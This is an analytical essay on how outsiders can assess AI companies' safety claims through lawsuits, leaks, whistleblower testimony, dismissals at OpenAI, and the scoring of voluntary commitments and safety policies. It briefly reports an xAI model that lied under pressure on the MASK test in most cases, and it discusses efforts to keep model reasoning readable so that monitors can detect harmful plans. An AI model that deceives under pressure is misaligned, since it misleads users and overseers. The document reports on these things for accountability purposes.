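Outsiders mostly see what litigants choose to quote. A commentator in Fortune (2026) thought both sides of Musk's case were performing, with each man using it to humiliate the other. ExxonMobil also complained of selective quotation, but its critics could point readers to the full documents, whereas much of Brockman's journal is still private. Until more of the source text is public, a short quotation in a court filing deserves about as much trust as one in a press release.

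People also write down ideas that they never act on, so an internal plan doesn't always show what a company will do. Brockman's November notes end with a ranked list of options, which included staying a nonprofit with much more funding and quitting to do something else. In February 2022, Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft, and one of its aims was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit kept that control.

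Evidence from court cases can also come out late. Brockman's notes became public more than eight years after he wrote them, and they describe a laboratory with a few dozen staff. They are much more useful for judging what OpenAI's founders said in 2017 than for predicting what the company will do next year.

Many cases never reach trial. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas over ChatGPT's place on the iPhone, with a trial set for March 15, 2027, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). Apple was a defendant until September 2026, when it settled on undisclosed terms. The settlement makes it less likely that the public will read Apple's messages about the ChatGPT deal.

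People write less once they expect a lawyer to read it. In December 2018, Altman offered to discuss fundraising and hardware with Musk but wrote that he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". He may have been worried about leaks rather than lawsuits, but either concern keeps details out of the record. Some people may also destroy records. In a 2026 trade secrets lawsuit, Apple alleged that a former engineer who had joined OpenAI told a colleague there to destroy evidence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Apple Accuses OpenAI Of Destroying Evidence In Trade Secret Suit*. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case and maintains that the engineer opened Apple's files only to help a former colleague. AI executives have now seen Brockman's notes come out in court, so if future lawsuits turn up no similar diary from 2026, that will be only slight evidence that nobody had such thoughts.

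## Leaks, resignations and whistleblowers

Court files usually describe decisions that are years old. People who work at an AI company, or have just left one, can describe last month's decisions, but they choose what to tell and when. Outsiders may get a document, a personal account, or only the news that somebody has quit.

| Material | How it becomes public | How outsiders can check it | Who selects it |
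|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked document | An employee or contractor passes it to a reporter or posts it | The company confirms it, or several recipients do | The leaker picks the document and the reporter picks the passages |
| Departure | The person announces it, or a reporter notices | The fact is easy to confirm and the reason is not | Reporters, who cover well-known people and ignore most others |
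| Testimony | Posts, interviews, open letters, public hearings | The employer can confirm the job, but only people who were present can confirm the events | The speaker, and whoever invited them to speak |

### Two leaked documents

In August 2025, Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, which staff and contractors used to decide what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. One rule allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversations. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed that passage after Reuters asked about it. A spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies, which he said prohibited content that sexualises children.

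By Meta's own account, its working rules contradicted its public policy. It is somewhat hard to accept that this was an error, because Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, though people do approve long documents without reading every example. Companies don't write manuals that detailed for the press, so the manual is strong evidence of what Meta told its staff to allow. It is weaker evidence of what the chatbots said to children, and it does not show whether Zuckerberg knew about the rule.

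A July 2025 memo from Dario Amodei to Anthropic's staff, obtained by WIRED, is harder to interpret. Amodei wrote that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although the money would probably enrich dictators. "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote. Anthropic had argued publicly that democracies should lead in AI, and in 2024 it had reportedly ruled out taking Saudi money. Amodei argued that the Gulf states had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without that money Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading developers. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the region, and he wanted the investors to have a financial stake but no control.

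The memo was more an explanation of a policy change than evidence of a false statement. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic relaxed a principle once it became expensive, and Amodei nearly conceded that. Anthropic then acted as the memo described, taking investment from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in its September 2025 funding round.

Amodei probably expected the memo to leak, since he warned staff that outsiders would accuse the company of hypocrisy. If so, he wrote it partly for those critics, which makes it a poorer guide to his private thinking than Brockman's notes are to Brockman's. The admission about dictators deserves more weight than the justification, because it was the part that embarrassed the company.

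### Departures read as signs

Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left in the few months leading up to August 2024. Many outsiders took the departures as a judgment on the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had also left OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that he could not explain all the resignations. He suspected that his former colleagues had left for the same reason he did, because they thought OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and unready to handle it.

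People also leave because they have a better offer, have lost an internal argument or are exhausted. Where they go next can narrow down the reason a little. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company. All three kept developing advanced AI, so they evidently didn't object to the technology itself, though they may well have objected to how OpenAI was handling it. It would also help to know how many people left OpenAI's other teams in the same months, because safety staff leaving five times as fast as salespeople would be much more significant than everyone leaving at a similar rate.

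### What Jacob Coxon saw and what he fears

Coxon, a researcher, announced on September 8, 2026, that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). On October 5 he testified before the New York City Council.

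Coxon's statements mix things he observed, judgements about his employers and a forecast. His most useful observation, in posts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, is that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while he hears "the same people express fear privately". If the warnings were marketing, executives would sound more alarmed in public than in private, and he described the reverse. But he named no executive or conversation in that claim, so nobody can check it directly.

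He also wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the risks but felt they had to race because someone less careful would otherwise win. He told the council that the companies run on a "startup mindset: Move fast, break things, fix them later", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). He has worked at both companies, so he can reasonably compare them, although other employees might describe them differently.

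Coxon forecast that it is "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this could end in human extinction. His three years in the industry qualify him to describe how companies train models, but they help him less with this forecast, because the outcome also depends on future inventions and government decisions. His access was also limited. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, and joined Anthropic no earlier than the start of 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). A pretraining researcher would learn a lot about how quickly models are improving and probably much less about why executives release them when they do.

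Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). An employee who publicly admits a weakness in his own team's work is more credible than one who praises it. But Hubinger's reply supports only part of what Coxon claimed. He agreed that people at Anthropic believe in the danger, but he also said the company was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's charge of irresponsibility.

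Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". According to Mint's *'World has to work together...'*, he added that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and had been criticising the industry's pace, not Anthropic. Coxon considered Anthropic more cautious than its rival, but his phrase "neither company" included Anthropic, and Amodei's summary omitted that.

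Selection also affected who testified at the hearing. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, was sponsoring a bill to regulate AI companies and had urged whistleblowers to testify. She invited Coxon, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). She had little reason to look for a former engineer who thought Anthropic was doing well, though the companies also sent witnesses.

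### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026. Korbak and Balesni were researchers who had campaigned to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can spot a model planning something harmful. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. All three had recently publicly expressed alarm about AI or about OpenAI.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. While looking for the source, OpenAI's security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, investigators suspected that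 the leaker was Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. They found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and the three say they never gave confidential information to outsiders.

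OpenAI's public explanation of the firings has stayed general. On October 1 it said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. On October 9 OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers had published the day before. It denied retaliation, saying, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." The Indian Express published the full statement in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

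An OpenAI research leader had also told staff in a memo that the company "strongly agreed" with the researchers' recommendations to keep models' reasoning readable, let outside auditors in and protect open discussion. A spokesperson gave part of this memo to the Journal, according to thezvi. Since OpenAI chose the extract, it deserves about as much weight as a press release.

The researchers describe three separate conversations. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without details, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. He was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, so talking to it was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings about unreadable reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He had shared a proposal with Greenblatt, but says he had permission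 and had removed company secrets.

Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. According to her account in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem, so it is unclear what the problem was. The spokeswoman also said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

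The researchers' account counts for more because it is more specific than OpenAI's and so easier to refute. But they have reputations to protect, and outsiders have only their word for what OpenAI told them. OpenAI's vagueness is weak evidence against it, because most employers avoid discussing dismissals whether or not they have behaved well. An employer could also refer to a worse, undisclosed breach in either case, so OpenAI's reference to one adds very little to its case.

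Mowshowitz argues that firing the three for safety advocacy would have been deeply stupid. OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, so it had a strong reason to avoid the appearance of retaliation. The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 over an alleged leak, points the other way. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers and was really fired for taking a security warning to the board. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. The two cases are consistent with a company that punishes critics or with one that is very strict about secrets.

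Both sides could be sincere. Balesni said part of him wishes it were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Investigators looking for a leak might have treated ordinary contact with auditors as suspicious, and executives might have believed them.

Several records could settle much of this. OpenAI should have its written rules on Signal and outside contacts from that summer, along with any messages authorising Balesni and Korbak to share what they did. Dated messages between executives would show whether they discussed removing the three before the leak inquiry began. The strongest evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees. Retaliation would be much more likely if colleagues who had also used disappearing messages with outsiders kept their jobs and only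 the outspoken critics lost theirs. If OpenAI had also dismissed people for the same conduct who had never criticised it, its account would be much more credible. The deleted chats are probably gone.

Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on October 29 what the three people it fired had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). Their letter set a deadline of November 13, but only a legal process such as discovery in a lawsuit could compel an answer.

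The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext for dropping outside auditors. It has not done so, and on November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Either way, the agreements reveal little about why OpenAI fired three people in October.

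### What secrecy terms keep from outsiders

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, in some cases worth millions of dollars. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. After Vox exposed the practice, chief executive Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents that he had signed and that contained the threat. He may not have read them closely, but he was responsible for what he signed. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

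The silence of people who left before then is therefore almost no evidence that they were satisfied. Kokotajlo's criticism is stronger evidence because he risked most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter. They wrote that insiders were among the few people who could hold the companies "accountable to the public" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers*, 2024), but that broad confidentiality agreements stood in the way. They asked companies not to punish staff who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group offered few details. The complaint was fair, but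 people who have signed such agreements would probably sound vague even if they knew a great deal.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks at companies that build the most powerful AI models. They may report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

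The law does not protect an employee who goes to a reporter, posts on X or confides in an outside safety group. Some of Korbak's internal warnings might qualify for protection if a court judged the danger specific enough, but Balesni's conversations with Greenblatt probably would not. The law therefore encourages employees to take information to officials, who may never publish it. Federal rules add protection on a narrower subject. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting securities violations to the SEC, and staff at listed companies, which now include Anthropic, are protected when they report suspected fraud against shareholders.

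The New York City Council is considering a bill that would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the resulting fines, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. A reward might encourage reports from people who would otherwise stay quiet, but it would also give some of them a reason to exaggerate.

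Secrecy terms also limit what employees can tell the public through auditors. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Wang worries that employees will be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

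### Weighing an insider

Outsiders can start by asking what the person was in a position to see. Korbak is a good witness to how OpenAI worked with METR, but not to what executives said about him after he left the room. Seniority doesn't always help, since a junior engineer may know better than the chief executive whether a particular test took place.

A source's motives deserve attention but seldom settle whether a claim is true. Coxon wanted AI companies to slow down, which helps explain why he spoke and which facts he chose, but it doesn't show that his colleagues were calm in private. A person who has joined a competitor, is suing the company or is campaigning for a law deserves more scrutiny, as does a current employee who owns shares and praises the company. People willing to lose money by speaking, as Kokotajlo was, are somewhat more likely to be sincere, though they can still be mistaken.

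Specific claims are more useful than general ones because records can prove or disprove them. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's emails could prove or disprove that account, but they could not disprove a remark about a "reckless culture". OpenAI later reported that when it replayed the attack, its new monitors raised the alarm more than 30 hours ahead. This gives the warning some support, although it is easier to detect an attack that has already happened.

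Corroboration is most useful when it comes from an independent source. Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote their letter together, so they are closer to one source than three on the points they share. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is stronger evidence because he still worked for the company Coxon was criticising.

The hardest problem is that both contented and frightened staff rarely speak out. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 asking the US government to help slow AI development. Wang guessed that this was 8–10% of the total workforce. The rest may have disagreed, worried about their jobs or never seen it. Public critics are far rarer, and their number tells us little unless we know what share of unhappy employees speak out. Suppose a company of 5,000 has 20 public critics. If one unhappy employee in five speaks out, 100 people are unhappy, but if only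 one in 100 does, 2,000 are. Dismissals and secrecy terms can lower that share without changing anyone's opinion, so a year of little public criticism from OpenAI staff after October 2026 would be poor evidence that they had stopped worrying.

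## Checking promises and policy positions against conduct

Outsiders can check some promises against the public record, without help from anyone inside the company. They can compare what the company said it would do with when it released a model, whether it published the model's safety report, and whether it backed or opposed a bill.

### Turning a promise into a score

Checking a promise starts with its exact words and date, because companies often paraphrase old promises in their own favour. Suppose a developer says it will "publish a safety report with every major release". Turning that into yes-or-no questions that a stranger could answer requires deciding which releases are major, whether "with" means on the same day, and whether the report must include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It is best to settle these points before looking at what the developer did, because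 people who dislike a company are tempted to read its promises strictly.

The checker then gathers evidence up to a fixed date, and two people score each question separately. Finally, the checker compares the promise with its later versions. If the October version includes the words "for generally available models", the developer may have kept both versions of the promise and still published less than readers expected in January.

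*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this method on a large scale. In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, to sign eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to mark AI-generated content, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

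The researchers broke these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording and adding criteria where it was too vague to score directly. For "empowering trust and safety teams", a company earned the point if its documents identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, earned it. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers call this agreement substantial, though two people answering at random would agree about half the time.

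The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public document, so a company that kept its promises but published nothing about them scores as badly as one that did nothing. If one company did all 30 things and described 12, it would score 40%, while a company that did 20 and described them all would score 67%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. Most companies could probably have said more about weight security, since at least one had documented each of the three security indicators, but silence there is especially easy to excuse because a detailed account of the defences could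 help a thief.

The scores can also overstate how well a company keeps its promises. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no such models. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. A published policy earns the same point whether or not the staff responsible for it can carry it out, and OpenAI's 83% covers the year in which Leike resigned, complaining about its safety culture.

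### Grades from a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It used company documents, news reports, outside research and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts chosen by the institute then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew. They used absolute standards and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

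The table shows the overall grade and three of the six areas for the American companies, beside their scores for the White House commitments.

| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | C | B- | D |
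| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D | D | F |

The two methods rank the companies similarly, but both depend heavily on what the companies publish, so their agreement is limited evidence that the rankings are accurate. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the panel disagreed.

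Mistral, a French developer that received an F, objected that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company told Axios that its customers decide how to deploy the models and can add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). This is a fair complaint about indicators that assume the developer controls how people use a model. It doesn't explain why Mistral had published no full safety framework, and the company also left the survey unanswered. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the experts share its concerns. A panel of sceptics about such risks would probably have graded every company more generously on existential safety.

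The index also doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises. A company that promised nothing and did nothing would fail without breaking a promise, while one that promised a great deal and delivered half of it might get a C. To find that out, we have to check each promise individually.

### OpenAI's 20%

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a team, led by Sutskever and Leike, that would try to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company pledged computing power to the effort, "20% of the compute we've secured to date".

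The phrase "to date" makes the promise much smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by that day. The pledge would be 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI was using 500 units a year by 2026, 5 units would be 1% of the total.

The team apparently received less than even this modest reading requires. In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it.

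That summer Altman wrote on X that, "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". Compared with what OpenAI had said in July 2023, this commitment was larger in one respect, because it no longer mentioned a cut-off date, and much looser in another, because "safety efforts" could include the filters that stop ChatGPT from producing offensive text.

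Altman's restatement of the pledge was inaccurate, as anyone can confirm by comparing the two texts. OpenAI also appears not to have kept the original pledge, at least towards the team it was made to. Leike is the only named source for that, however, and the four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could in theory still use the promised amount of computing power for the same research. Its usage records would show how much it has used so far. There is no good evidence about whether the pledge was sincere. OpenAI could have meant it in July 2023 and found by the following spring that its products needed the same chips.

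### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the first safety framework from a major developer. It tied each level of dangerous capability to a set of safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if Anthropic couldn't put the safeguards in place in time.

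The policy has changed eight times since then. Anthropic keeps the old versions on its website (Anthropic, 2026), which makes this the easiest of the four promises to trace. The table lists the most relevant changes.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safeguards for each capability level, with a pause if they aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible testing, at least every six months instead of every three |
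| 2.1 | March 2025 | New capability thresholds; no more promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more commitment to pause; regular Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals |
| 3.1–3.3 | April–May 2026 | Clearer right to pause voluntarily; a larger role for the Long-Term Benefit Trust in outside reviews |
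| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Anthropic's summaries of these changes are useful but incomplete. The changelog lists the removal of the promise to define tests in advance under version 2.1, but readers who compared the texts found that it was already missing from version 2.0. Anyone tracking a safety framework should compare the full text of each version.

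Anthropic has also reported some of its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal. The company deserves a little credit for disclosing lapses that outsiders would probably never have noticed, though they were small and it chose which to describe.

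The change in February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic gave three main reasons for rewriting the policy. First, capability thresholds were harder to judge than it had expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for later levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

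These reasons rest on an argument about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Neither situation seems likely to arise soon, because several companies now release comparable models within months of each other and their safety practices differ widely.

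Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter replied that Anthropic's employees had never told him the policy depended on what other companies did, and that its text read as unconditional.

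Both have a point, because the old policy contained an escape clause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund report that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened this to any case in which a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But the opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so anyone who read only that summary would have thought the promise much firmer than it was.

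Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to restore its pledge to pause, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened similar pledges. Williams and Freund were also unhappy at first, but came to a mildly favourable view of the new policy. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also liked the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

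This is better described as a failure of follow-through than as a lie. Anthropic withdrew its central promise when keeping it began to look burdensome, but it announced and explained the change, left the old text online, and says it acted before reaching the levels at which the hardest requirements would have applied. The summary in version 2.2 was also inaccurate, or at least badly incomplete. Karnofsky wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). Nobody would have felt that pressure if the staff had thought the policy was just for show, so the pledge probably meant something inside Anthropic, though Karnofsky was also explaining why the company should drop it.

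Anthropic has so far kept some of the smaller promises that replaced the pause. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, about six months after the first, as the new policy requires. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it also met one of its public safety goals on October 6, nearly three months early. The goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic set this goal and judged its own result, so meeting it early is weaker evidence than it may appear.

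Then, on the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary". This promise is stronger than the July policy, in which Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing outside the two situations described above. If Anthropic intends the promise to be binding, it should include it in the next version of the policy.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Anthropic was keeping a promise to go slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that Amodei compared progress to a car that used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, and suggested driving at 90. The evaluator METR has found that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. That seems to contradict the promise, but Anthropic could be keeping it if it was able to go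 three times as fast, and only Anthropic knows how fast it could have gone.

### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, xAI published a framework with an unusually clear rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test that establishes what a model takes to be true and then pressures it to say otherwise. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

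This is the clearest failure to follow through among the four. The rule set a numerical limit, and the company's own published score was well over it. The company's explanation would have been more convincing if the rule had already included the exception. Gallagher also points out that lying is arguably more dangerous in a coding model than in one that only answers questions, because coding models often act on their own.

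xAI reported accurately, since it disclosed the figure that showed it had broken the rule. But the release came only a week after the rule, which raises doubts about the company's sincerity. xAI must have been preparing both documents at about the same time, so somebody probably could have noticed the conflict. Perhaps nobody meant the rule to stop a release. Or perhaps the people who wrote it never spoke to the people about to ship the model, which would be ordinary decoupling.

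Later in 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but she also puts it just below the limit, so it must be the rate of lying.) This time the company complied with the letter of its rule. But a result so close to the limit is weak evidence that the model was really below it, since chance alone would typically move the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.6 percentage points. A more basic objection is that the rule permits a model that lies almost half the time under pressure.

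### Google's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, calling it experimental, and within days opened it to free users of the Gemini app. It published no safety report until April 16, when it released a short model card (its name for a system card). It published more detail later. Under the White House commitments, Google had agreed to publish reports, including safety evaluations, for all significant new public releases. It had also agreed at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how it managed serious risks.

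Google replied that the March version was experimental, that it had tested the model before release, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

Whether Google failed to follow through depends on what "public release" means. Most people would call a model public if anyone can use it for free, whatever label the company gives it, and by that definition Google's report was about three weeks late. But the White House text set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still counted. Nothing suggests that the company made a false statement about the model or never intended to publish. The delay still mattered, because during that time outsiders couldn't check Google's assurance that it had tested the model.

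In a similar case in February 2026, according to Gallagher, Google released an updated Deep Think mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run more safety tests. A week afterwards Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on it all along. If she is right, the spokesperson's first answer was false, though the spokesperson may not have known.

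OpenAI has also relied on its own reading of a disputed rule. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Critics thought the rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, found the text unambiguous. Gallagher notes that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a release. In practice, the company interprets its own rules, usually when the model is already finished.

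### What companies ask of governments

Outsiders can also compare a company's public support for regulation with what it tells officials, some of which becomes public. Companies that lobby the US federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which bills they discussed. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period, while Meta, a much larger company with many other concerns, spent about $24 million in 2024.

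These reports show that AI companies wanted more influence in Washington, but not which policies they wanted. A company pressing for strict rules would file much the same form as one trying to block them. Letters and position papers are more informative.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. The following month TIME published documents obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They showed that in September 2022, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as "high-risk", a category with strict requirements. The final law took roughly the approach OpenAI favoured, though other companies had lobbied for it too.

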